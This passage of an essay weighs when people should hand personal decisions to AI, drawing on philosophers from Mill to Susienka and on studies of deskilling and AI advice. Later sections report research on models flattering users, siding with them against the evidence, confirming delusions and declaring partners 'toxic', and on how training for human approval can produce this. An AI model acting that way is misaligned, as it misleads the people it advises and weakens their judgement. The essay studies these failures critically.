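Even so, the result is hard to explain if all these people faced options that were equally good for their happiness, because following the coin should then have made no difference on average. Some of them were probably too cautious, and an adviser can warn people about that without knowing what they value. Levitt goes further in the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), offering the rule of thumb that anyone who can't decide should choose the change. That rule is too general, given how little he found out about moving or having children. Measuring happiness after six months also does not answer Pettigrew's question, since a banker who becomes a teacher may be happier partly because he has stopped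 caring about what he gave up.

### Which everyday decisions are like this

Most everyday decisions belong to neither kind. Someone who wants the fastest route home, or the cheapest of several mortgages with the same terms, already has a goal and can use evidence to work out how to reach it. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision to AI depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. Leaving a violent partner is an enormous step and can be very difficult, but the options are not on a par, because safety is better. Coffee and tea may be on a par, even though it hardly matters which one a person drinks.

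Parity is most plausible when two good options serve different values, such as careers in law and philosophy, life in the city and in the country, or a job with more money and one with more free time. A choice is more likely to be transformative when a person has experienced nothing like it and it may change what she cares about. Paul's examples include having a first child and getting a cochlear implant, a device that can give some deaf people a sense of hearing. Religious conversion and emigration may also be transformative. Having a second child is less likely to be, because the parents already know roughly what to expect.

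The same decision can be of different kinds for different people. Moving to a distant city might transform someone who has never left home, but not someone who has moved four times and knows how she copes. The woman with the job offer may think staying is clearly better if her ill father needs her nearby this year and nobody else can help, even if the two jobs would otherwise be on a par.

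## Reasons to delegate a decision and reasons to make it oneself

When one option really is better, a machine may be able to identify it. Suppose a machine would choose better, by her own values, than the woman with the job offer. The last step of the argument for letting machines decide is that her judgement is then obsolete.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority must meet two conditions to be legitimate. People who follow its instructions must do what they have reason to do more reliably than people who rely on themselves, and the matter must be one where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing an antibiotic clearly meets the second condition, but many people would say that choosing a husband does not, even if a matchmaker had an excellent record.

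### The case for delegating

People avoided decisions long before they had machines to help them. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) analyse the strategies they use. A second-order decision is a choice of strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. A former smoker may adopt a rule never to have a cigarette, which settles every later case. Someone curious about law can take a small, reversible step, such as a night class. A busy shopper picks a toothpaste without comparing them all. People also delegate, leaving the choice to a spouse, a friend or an expert.

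Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest, as a rough generalisation, that rational people try to minimise the sum of two costs:

total cost = cost of deciding + cost of errors

Making a decision takes time and money, and can also bring boredom, anxiety and the prospect of regret. Suppose the woman would need four hours to compare phone contracts and would overpay by $30, while a machine's pick would take none of her time but make her overpay by $60. The machine chooses worse, but she should still delegate if an hour of her time is worth more than $7.50. If the machine also makes fewer mistakes than she does, as it often does with predictions, she saves time and gets a better choice.

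Delegating a decision to another person gives them the work, which can be unfair. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give the example of a parent who leaves a child's drinking problem entirely to the other parent. An LLM can compare fifty contracts in a minute, and nobody else has to do the work. Delegating has therefore become less burdensome for a huge number of decisions, including many that people used to make badly because they were tired or in a hurry.

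The delegate still has to be trustworthy, and it takes effort to find out whether it is. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that a delegate's power can range from advice to full authority, and that the person who delegates can keep the right to take the decision back. The woman might let an app renew her phone contract each year as long as the price stays below a limit she sets.

Choosing to delegate a decision is a way of exercising autonomy, or running one's life by one's own standards, even if it might seem to give up control. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1988 that autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. On his account, someone who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery is not less autonomous for that reason alone. Similarly, a woman who has thought about what deserves her attention, and decides that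 phone contracts don't, is still running her life by her own standards.

This defence covers only delegation that people chose. A driver who follows Google Maps for years because it is available, as Harari describes, may never have decided to stop learning the streets. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe paternalism as delegation without consent, and a video app that plays the next video without asking comes close to that. The defence also works better for arrangements that people can leave. John Stuart Mill thought adults should be free to make almost any choice that harmed nobody else, but he thought they should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because that choice would end their freedom to choose.

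Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit count deciding almost entirely as a burden in their sum, although they mention that some people may enjoy it. If making a decision can also be valuable, their sum is incomplete, and a machine might not be the right one to decide even if it made fewer errors and spared people the burden.

### Mill on choosing one's own life

Mill gave the classic argument for that value in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make choices, and that these abilities grow with use, as muscles do. A man who lets others choose his plan of life needs no ability except "the ape-like one of imitation". Mill conceded that such a man might be guided along a good path and kept from harm, but asked what he would be worth as a human being. He also thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect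 people of his day for automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers.

Mill's second argument is that adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. This is a reason to expect a person to choose better than the machine, so it doesn't help when the machine would choose better. For those cases, the argument about faculties has to show that choosing is worth something even when the result is worse.

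People do value some activities in this way. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet millions of people still play without asking a program for each move. But a bad choice of job, unlike a bad chess move, can harm someone for years. If the woman values choosing for herself, she has to weigh that against the harm she would avoid by letting the machine choose. Giving up the choice might be worthwhile only if the machine would choose much better than she would.

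The argument also does not apply equally to all choices. Nobody thinks less of a man for buying bread instead of growing wheat, and he can use the time he saves to exercise his faculties on something more interesting. Mill was writing mainly about plans of life and the pressure to follow custom. He also thought it absurd for people to ignore what others had learned before them, and believed an adult should use that experience but interpret it in his own way. The woman would be doing this if she asked a machine how moving had turned out for other people and then considered how similar their lives were to hers.

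### What people will pay for control

Mill claimed that choosing is good for people. Economists have asked the narrower question of whether people want to choose even when it costs them money. This preference is hard to measure, because people may keep control only because they expect better results.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the two motives with a two-part experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In the first part, one participant could either run a project or let a partner run it. Whoever ran it chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. Before learning what the partner would do, the participant stated the lowest effort from the partner at which she would hand over control. At that level, she should have found keeping control and handing it over equally attractive.

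Each choice amounted to a gamble, with a particular chance of a particular payment. In the second part, the researchers offered participants the same gambles with no project and no partner, and asked how much guaranteed money each was worth to them. If participants had cared only about money, the gambles from keeping control and from handing it over should have been worth the same. On average, the gamble from handing over control was worth about 17 percent more, which means participants had demanded that much extra before they would let someone else decide.

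A machine that serves what people want should therefore take their wish for control into account, just as it would their taste in food. But a wish for control might be a mistake, like a taste for something unhealthy. It may also be limited, since someone who would give up 17 percent of a payment to stay in charge might not give up half of it. The figure is also an average, measured with small sums and a human partner whose interests partly differed from the participant's. People might be more willing to give control to a machine that has no stake in the money, or they might be less willing.

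Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people also sometimes give something up to avoid control. Someone may dread being responsible for a choice and hand it over even though she would have chosen correctly. Control therefore probably has negative value for some decisions. The same person may be glad to let someone else choose her phone contract but furious if they chose where she lives.

### Answering to other people

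Control over a decision matters mainly to the person who has it. But the people affected by the decision may also care about how it was made, as well as how it turned out.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people lose something when AI makes certain decisions about them, even if it always reaches the conclusion human experts would have reached. Her main examples are a judge sentencing a defendant and a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment. Both have special duties to the person in front of them. She thinks those duties include what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, she says, respect requires a person who understands what it will mean for that individual and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision.

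On her view, a judge who reads out a sentence chosen by an AI system without endorsing it has failed the defendant, even if the sentence is fair. The judge loses something too, because she is less likely to ask whether a harsh law is right if she only passes on results than if she must apply it herself to someone standing in front of her.

One compromise is for a machine to recommend and a human to approve. Susienka doubts this is enough, because people under pressure to be efficient will rarely overrule the system. She quotes Karen Yeung, who warned in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that such people may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control.

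The main objection is that a defendant may lose his freedom for the sake of this kind of respect. In the simulations based on New York bail records, an algorithm could have jailed far fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. A defendant whom the algorithm would have released might reasonably prefer it to a judge who jailed him with a full sense of how serious that was. Susienka accepts part of this objection. She says that some people may prefer an AI judge, for example if courts have a history of treating people like them unfairly, and that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall.

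She also overstates part of her case. She objects that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and says that probabilities give no information about an individual case. But a doctor who says an operation is risky for a particular patient is relying on what happened to similar patients. If their outcomes were not evidence about this patient's risk, medical experience would be useless.

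Her argument is about people in official roles, which the woman doesn't have here, but the woman's choice still affects her father. If he asks why she is leaving while he is ill, and she answers that an app recommended it, he could fairly feel that she hadn't considered him. Asking the app could still have been reasonable, since it may have reminded her that he dislikes hospitals or found him a driver. But to be able to answer him, she has to look at the reasons and decide whether she accepts them, much as Hills wanted Eleanor to do with moral advice.

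In the example of the child's drinking problem, a father who leaves the whole matter to an LLM instead of his wife doesn't burden her with it. But he still abandons his own responsibility, and his child would be right to mind.

### Reckoning and judgement

Susienka thinks AI cannot bear moral weight because it lacks self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed a fuller version of this idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes judgement from reckoning, which is the skilful manipulation of representations, such as words, numbers or maps, without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", suited to the situation at hand.

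Judgement in this sense requires much more than deciding what to do in a particular case. Smith requires a system that can distinguish things from its representations of them, and what is actual from what is merely possible, and that cares about the difference. A phone may calculate that the drive to the hospital takes 20 minutes. If its map is out of date and the bridge has closed, the error matters to the woman, whose father is waiting in pain, but not to the phone. Smith did not claim that only humans could ever have judgement, but he saw no sign that the methods of the time were leading to it.

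Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had drawn a similar distinction in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, between deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, and choosing, which depends on judgement and values. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He also thought that computers should not replace judges or psychiatrists even if they became capable of the work, because they would lack the understanding that comes from living a human life. Better technology could not remove this objection, though it could in principle resolve Smith's doubts.

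MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* warns that people may come to see what is right as just the correct result of a calculation. Smith similarly feared that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would start to expect less judgement from each other.

People often fail to meet Smith's standard. They choose flats when they are tired, take jobs to impress their parents and vote out of habit. Smith admits that judgement is an ideal people do not always live up to. But then their capacity for judgement is not enough to show that they should decide. If a person rarely uses that capacity, and a machine without it makes fewer and less serious mistakes, the people affected may be better off letting the machine decide. To find out, they would need to compare how often each goes wrong, and how badly.

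The line between reckoning and judgement is also hard to draw. In the eighteenth century, people saw great feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but stopped once machines could do arithmetic. Anyone who relies on the distinction therefore risks reserving the word "judgement" for whatever machines cannot yet do. Some philosophers would reject the distinction. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reason is "nothing but reckoning". A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, might see choosing well as a very large calculation.

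Smith's distinction is more useful as a warning that we may be asking the wrong question than as a way to rank minds. If the woman asks which job will pay more over ten years, a machine can answer correctly without checking whether pay is what she should be asking about. An LLM might well raise the point, especially if she has mentioned her father. But she will live with the result, so she has the strongest reason to check that she is asking the right question.

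### Practical wisdom and practice

Even people who judge badly may get better with experience. Aristotle thought that people become generous by doing generous things, and that they acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, through long experience of particular situations. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman draw on this idea to warn that if AI takes over people's ordinary practical judgements, people will lose the practice that makes them good at judging.

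One of their examples is a telephone appeal for the orphans of police officers. To respond well, a person must consider whether the appeal is genuine, what she can afford this month, what she has already given and how this cause compares with others. Doing this well repeatedly makes her generous, while giving nothing makes her stingy. An app that allocated her donations might send the money to better causes, but she would get no practice at weighing them.

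Lois Forer, an American judge, gave a man less than the minimum sentence after he used a toy gun to rob a taxi driver. He had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family. She let him work during the day and return to jail at night. A higher court imposed the minimum sentence, and she resigned. Rules had taken away her discretion, much as an algorithm might, and the job was no longer worth doing without it.

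Eisikovits and Feldman expect many automated decisions to become fairer than human ones. This raises the objection that people harmed by bad judgement may have a stronger claim to a fair decision than others have to practise their judgement on them. They answer that the ability to judge is a large part of what people value about themselves, and that losing it at work may weaken it at home too. Optimists say that people will have more free time for family, hobbies and other ways of practising judgement. That could happen, depending on how people use the time.

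Aristotle also accepted that people begin by following others who judge well. A machine could help at that stage. A young man who asks an LLM how to respond to a grieving friend might learn what to notice and need less help next time. But he might equally ask every time and learn nothing.

### What happens to skills people stop using

The best-known evidence on deskilling, the loss of an ability after a machine takes over the task, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had started using an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors there still did some examinations without the system, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those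 from the three months after.

| Period | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that constant help had made the doctors less attentive when working alone.

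The study was observational, and other things changed as well. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before the centres introduced it. Deskilling alone could explain that only if it outweighed the AI's help, so the patients or working conditions may also have differed.

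Experiments give clearer evidence about learning. In research published by Anthropic in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a set of programming tools they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked it for explanations tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

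Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with access to a standard chatbot scored 48 percent higher on mathematics practice problems, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that among 50 drivers, those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had relied on satellite navigation more in the meantime. That fits Harari's remark about losing his feel for the city, but 13 people is a very small group.

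Together these studies make it likely that people lose some skills, or never acquire them, if machines do the work, but they do not show that this happens to the skill of deciding how to live. The studies could measure performance because an adenoma is either there or not and a quiz has an answer key. Decisions about jobs and marriages have no agreed score, so nobody has been able to measure whether people get worse at them after delegating.

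Practice must also work differently for such decisions. A doctor may do a thousand colonoscopies in a few years, but most people decide whether to move to a distant city only a handful of times. Any skill they have at it must come from smaller decisions, from advising friends or from watching how other people's choices turned out. It would matter a great deal which small decisions teach it. Comparing phone tariffs probably teaches very little about loyalty to a sick parent, while deciding whether to cancel on a friend may teach much more.

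Losing a skill is not always worth preventing. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to notice a machine's mistakes, as the Polish doctors do when the software fails to mark a growth.

### Four questions to ask about a decision

How strong these considerations are varies so much from one decision to the next that a general policy of delegating, or of refusing to, would make little sense. Four questions help with a particular case:

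1. Is the goal settled?
2. Can anyone check the results?
3. Can the person undo the decision?
4. Does it matter who chose?

Somebody has to settle the goal before a machine can look for the best way to reach it. Without a way to check the results, nobody has good evidence that the machine chooses better than a person. Letting it make decisions that can be undone is a low-risk way to find out. The last question covers people's wish for control, the practice they get from choosing and what they owe to others.

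| Decision | Goal settled? | Results checkable? | Can be undone? | Matters who chose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route home | Yes | Yes, the same day | Yes, next time | No |
| Phone contract | Nearly | Yes, from the bills | Yes, perhaps for a fee | Hardly |
| Prostate cancer screening | Often not | For large groups | Not fully | Yes |
| Apology to a friend | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Job in a distant city | Not yet | In part | In part | Yes |

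A driver can let her phone choose the route, but if she wants to keep her sense of direction, she might find her own way once a week. She can also let a program choose her phone contract, once she has told it how much data she uses and whether she is willing to change networks, and then check the bill after a month.

A patient with a suspected infection usually just wants to know whether he has it, and he can leave the choice of test to a doctor or a reliable machine. The decision to be screened for prostate cancer is harder to delegate. In a large European trial, screening prevented about one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited over 23 years, according to results published in 2025. Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused any trouble, and treatment can leave men impotent or incontinent. Two men with identical risks could reasonably make different choices.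 A machine could estimate each man's odds better than he could, but he has to decide how much a small chance of a longer life is worth to him and, because it is his body, consent to the test.

A machine's better wording can make an apology worse. When a man apologises for missing his friend's wedding, she wants to know that he understands why it hurt and is sorry. If she finds out that an assistant noticed the offence, decided that he should apologise and sent the message, she has learned almost nothing about him. He could still ask a machine beforehand how his absence might have looked to her. If the answer makes him see what he did, the apology can be entirely his own.

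The job offer involves several kinds of decision. The woman can leave the pay, the rent and the train times to a machine. She should not let it decide how much her friends and her father matter compared with her work, because she has not settled that herself and they have a stake in how she settles it. She can, however, make the decision easier to reverse. She could ask the firm for a trial month and rent out her flat instead of selling it. She could also adopt a rule, such as coming home if her father can no longer manage alone. A month in the city would provide evidence of how she lives there, which neither she nor the machine has now.

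## What happens when people follow AI advice

If step 5 of the argument is right and machines decide better than people in private life, then people who take a machine's advice about their own lives should do better than people who don't. Researchers have recently begun to test this. Good advice can fail because the person doesn't get it out of the conversation, doesn't act on it, or acts on it and is no better off.

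### How the advice compares with other people's

Readers on Reddit, a discussion site, vote on each other's answers, so the top comment under a request for advice is one they preferred to many others. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 requests from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer them. The 161 raters worked in jobs such as teaching, recruitment, counselling and personal training. Without knowing who had written what, each rater judged four answers to each of two requests: the top comment, another highly rated comment and the two AI answers.

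Raters found both models' answers clearer, more supportive, more likely to work and better suited to the person asking than the top comment, and they were more willing to go back to the same source. The models' lead grew when raters were asked which answer would do the most good over several months. Raters often guessed correctly that an answer came from an AI, but still preferred it. They rated GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5 on nearly everything, so a model that does better on general benchmarks doesn't necessarily give better advice.

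This is a harder test for the models than a comparison with average strangers. But nobody followed any of the advice, so the ratings measure only how good it looked to people who give advice for a living. Length may also have helped the models' ratings. On the 25 requests used in a second study, the top comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's answers 191. In that study, an LLM revised the human comments in two ways. One set of revisions averaged 317 words, and a new group of 49 raters ranked it best overall. The other set followed the first raters' suggestions but stayed at about 120 words, and it ranked last. Longer answers may be more thorough, or they may only seem so.

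The comparison also leaves out friends, whom most of us would ask first. Advice from a stranger on Reddit, like advice from the model, is based only on what is in the post. The woman with the job offer has friends who have known her for years, and no rater compared a model's advice with theirs.

### Getting good advice out of a conversation

The medical study by Andrew Bean and his colleagues at Oxford found a large gap between the knowledge a model contains and what its users learn from it. The researchers took the situations that the three models had handled alone and gave them to 1,298 British adults, asking them to imagine the problem was their own. They randomly assigned each person to use one of the models or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

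People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, compared with 94.9 percent for the models alone. They chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, compared with 56.3 percent for the models alone. They did no better than the people without a model. Many left out important symptoms, and some ignored the model's correct suggestions. The models tested alone were given descriptions written by doctors, which already contained the relevant facts. Someone with a headache doesn't know which of the day's events matter, so relevant details can be missing unless the model prompts for them.

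Models newer than these three may ask better questions and narrow the gap, but a high score on complete written cases wouldn't show that they do. With the job offer, a model might likewise weigh everything the woman tells it perfectly and still give poor advice because she never mentioned that her father is ill.

### Following advice and feeling better

The best test so far of whether AI advice improves people's lives comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, work or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants reported what they had done and how they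 felt.

Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5 percent said they had, because the model also made suggestions about hobbies. People followed health advice most often (73.0 percent) and career advice least often (64.8 percent).

The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and anxiety into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If one unit is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, the interval is consistent with only a small benefit or a small harm. Symptoms of depression or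 anxiety became noticeably worse in about 6 to 8 percent of people, with similar rates in every group.

People who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than people who hadn't. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because the difference was larger in the control group, where people who followed a suggestion about their hobby improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. People who feel ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better soon afterwards. Participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so only the comparison between the randomly chosen groups shows what the conversations caused.

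Luettgau and his co-authors worry that people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. More than 60 percent followed advice that was hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have serious consequences. Whether that is reckless depends on the advice. Someone who is advised to see a doctor about a lump, for example, is right to follow that high-stakes advice. The researchers also had GPT-4o itself rate the stakes, and few conversations fell into the highest category.

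The trial has other limits. It used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 and is old by current standards. Each person had one conversation and later reported whether they had followed the advice. A separate program also checked every message and replaced harmful ones before anyone saw them, though on later inspection only about 0.09 percent of messages were potentially harmful. Without the program, 22 people would have seen at least one.

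The choice of control group matters more for step 5. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result compares getting advice about a problem with having a pleasant chat. We can't learn from it how people would have done if they had thought the problem over alone or called a friend. Three weeks is also a short time to judge career advice. A woman who moves away from her friends for a better job may well feel worse after three weeks but be glad of the move years later.

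### Advice from a model that knows more about the person

In half of the advice conversations in the British trial, GPT-4o had the participant's demographic details, questionnaire answers and some background on the problem. Personal information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. At the follow-up, these participants' well-being was 0.05 higher than that of people who got advice without personal information, which only brought them level with the people who had talked about hobbies.

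*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined personalisation over a longer period. In it, 992 people talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model had a summary of a long survey each participant had filled in beforehand. Another group's model had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's model had no information about the participant.

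Over the week, people in all three groups felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on these changes, or on how much people regretted what they had told the model. In a final task, the model suggested alternative uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used the personalised models accepted no more of the impossible uses than the others did. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that a model with a long memory will make people credulous, but judging uses for a household object is very different from judging advice about a marriage.

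After the first day, people with personalised models said they were less inclined to take the advice than people with the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model they have only just started using seems to have information about them. But the group whose model was supposed to draw on earlier conversations was also less inclined to take the advice, and on the first day there were none. For that group, at least, the model's instructions to personalise its answers probably mattered more than any information it had.

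By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Two of the groups had become less comfortable asking people, but the group whose model used the survey had not. Every group used a chatbot that week, so the change may have had other causes. If talking to a model does make people less willing to ask their friends, the woman with the job offer could end up not consulting the people who know most about her.

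### Advice that sides with the person asking

A model can also please people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. In a 2026 article in Science, the Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng and five colleagues put questions about people's conduct to 11 models and compared the answers with human ones. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did, including in cases where the user had deceived someone or broken the law. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. When readers had voted against the person posting, the models still took that person's side about half the time.

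The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people to test the effects of such answers. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a more neutral one. A single conversation with the sycophantic model made people surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Even so, they trusted it more than the neutral model and were keener to use it again.

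The experiments measured what people said they would do, and someone who is cross after a conversation may still apologise the next morning. A model is sometimes right to agree with its user, but if it always agrees, its agreement gives her no information about whether she is right. If the woman and her would-be manager each described their quarrel to such a model, it could tell each of them that the other was unreasonable. Both would then be less ready to make peace, and she might turn down a good job as a result.

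### Asking a model to decide

How much of this matters depends on what people ask for. The woman could ask a model what to consider, or she could ask it what to do. Cheng is also the first author of a study of this difference, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*. It sorts personal questions into eight roles that a user can give a model. In four of them the model acts as an oracle and supplies the judgement, the decision or the words. In the other four it helps the user to work these out. Applied to the job offer, they look like this:

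| Task | Oracle role | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my father hurt that I might go?" | Contextualizer: "Why might he have gone quiet?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Would it be selfish to leave?" | Deliberator: "How might people disagree about this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
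| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write to the firm and say no." | Editor: "Make my letter to the firm shorter." |

Cheng and her co-authors had an LLM sort messages into these roles, after checking that its labels agreed reasonably well with two human experts' labels. In two public collections of chats, people treated the model as an oracle in more than 90 percent of personal questions about how to interpret or judge something. Questions about what to do were more evenly divided, and people asked the model to choose in about 45 percent of them.

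To see whether people's habits had changed, the researchers asked users of ChatGPT and Claude to run their chat histories through an analysis tool and share only the resulting labels. Fifty-two people did, providing labels for 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose over time. Its correlation with time, counted in three-month periods, was 0.80, which measures how steadily the share rose but not by how much. Requests for decisions and interpretations became more common, while requests for a list of options became rarer.

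Most of the 52 participants did not know how they were using the models. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the roles by how often they thought they used each one, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. On average they ranked decision-maker fourth, but it was the most common. When people placed a supporting role in their top three, it was actually among their three least common 40 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for oracle roles. One participant was shocked to find that 66 percent of their use was asking what to think or do.

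When the researchers asked participants how they felt about their AI use, 25 said it was about right, 23 said it was more than they wanted and 4 said it was less. Nineteen said they would rely less on models for answers of this kind, and 7 planned to use AI more. It is not known whether any of them changed their use.

These people are not typical, because the researchers accepted only those who regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot, and most who qualified never sent in their data. The roles also measure how people word their requests. People often ask friends "Should I take the job?" and ignore the answer, so asking a chatbot the same question doesn't show that they have delegated the decision. A request to draft an email asking for a deadline extension also counts as oracle use, though few people would regret handing that over. The rise could reflect changes in the models or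 in what people use them for as much as a growing readiness to let machines judge.

Two experiments suggest what encourages oracle questions. In the first, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, some with an AI and some with what they believed was another participant. Oracle questions made up 20.0 percent of the messages to the AI and 11.1 percent of those to the supposed participant, and requests for a decision accounted for most of the difference. But the supposed participant was also an LLM, told to act human, so its replies may have invited fewer of these requests.

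The second analysis used records from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. Oracle questions made up 5.4 percent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 percent of those to the challenging one and 4.4 percent of those to the balanced one. Flattery is therefore not the only cause. A chatbot that keeps taking a position, for or against the user, seems to encourage people to ask for its position. The differences are small, but they show that developers can influence how much people defer to chatbots.

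### Conversations that could lead people astray

A much larger study looked for conversations in which relying on a model might do harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's model Claude during one week of December 2025. Other Claude models read and rated the conversations, so that the researchers did not have to look at users' private messages. They rated three kinds of distortion:

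- Reality distortion, where a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs. In severe cases the model confirmed delusions, such as that government agents were stalking the user.
- Value judgement distortion, where someone hands moral judgements to the model. It might declare a partner "toxic" and say that the user must leave.
- Action distortion, where someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the model has written word for word.

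All three ratings measure the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred. Patients depend on a doctor's knowledge and prescriptions, so she could harm them, but whether she does depends on how she treats them. Someone who asks Claude whether she treated her sister fairly may get an answer that fully fits her own values. The researchers could rarely tell whether an answer did, because transcripts don't usually show people's values.

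Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. These averages are less useful for judging the risk of asking for relationship advice, because they include programming, which made up about 40 percent of use and rarely raised such problems. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 percent of those about health and about 5 percent of those about society and culture.

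Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that people had acted on a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and regretted acting on the model's advice in 0.018 percent. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then come back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably minimums, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. But classifier errors could also inflate such small rates. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 percent even if nobody had been harmed.

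Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, which has an interest in how its product looks. Outsiders could not have done the study, since they have no access to the conversations. Anthropic's models also did the rating. Their ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study covers only one company's users and treats each conversation separately, so it can't track what happens to people after they get advice. It also didn't count the conversations that helped someone see a situation more clearly or act more in line with their values. The rates therefore can't show whether Claude does people more harm than good.

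### Training on approval

The sycophantic model in the Science experiments was also the one that people trusted more. This helps to explain how developers can end up with such models without wanting them. In a common method of training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which they will choose. It gives each answer a score r, so that:

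P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The developer then trains the LLM to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the training works perfectly, it changes the odds of giving answer A rather than answer B like this:

new odds = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / k)

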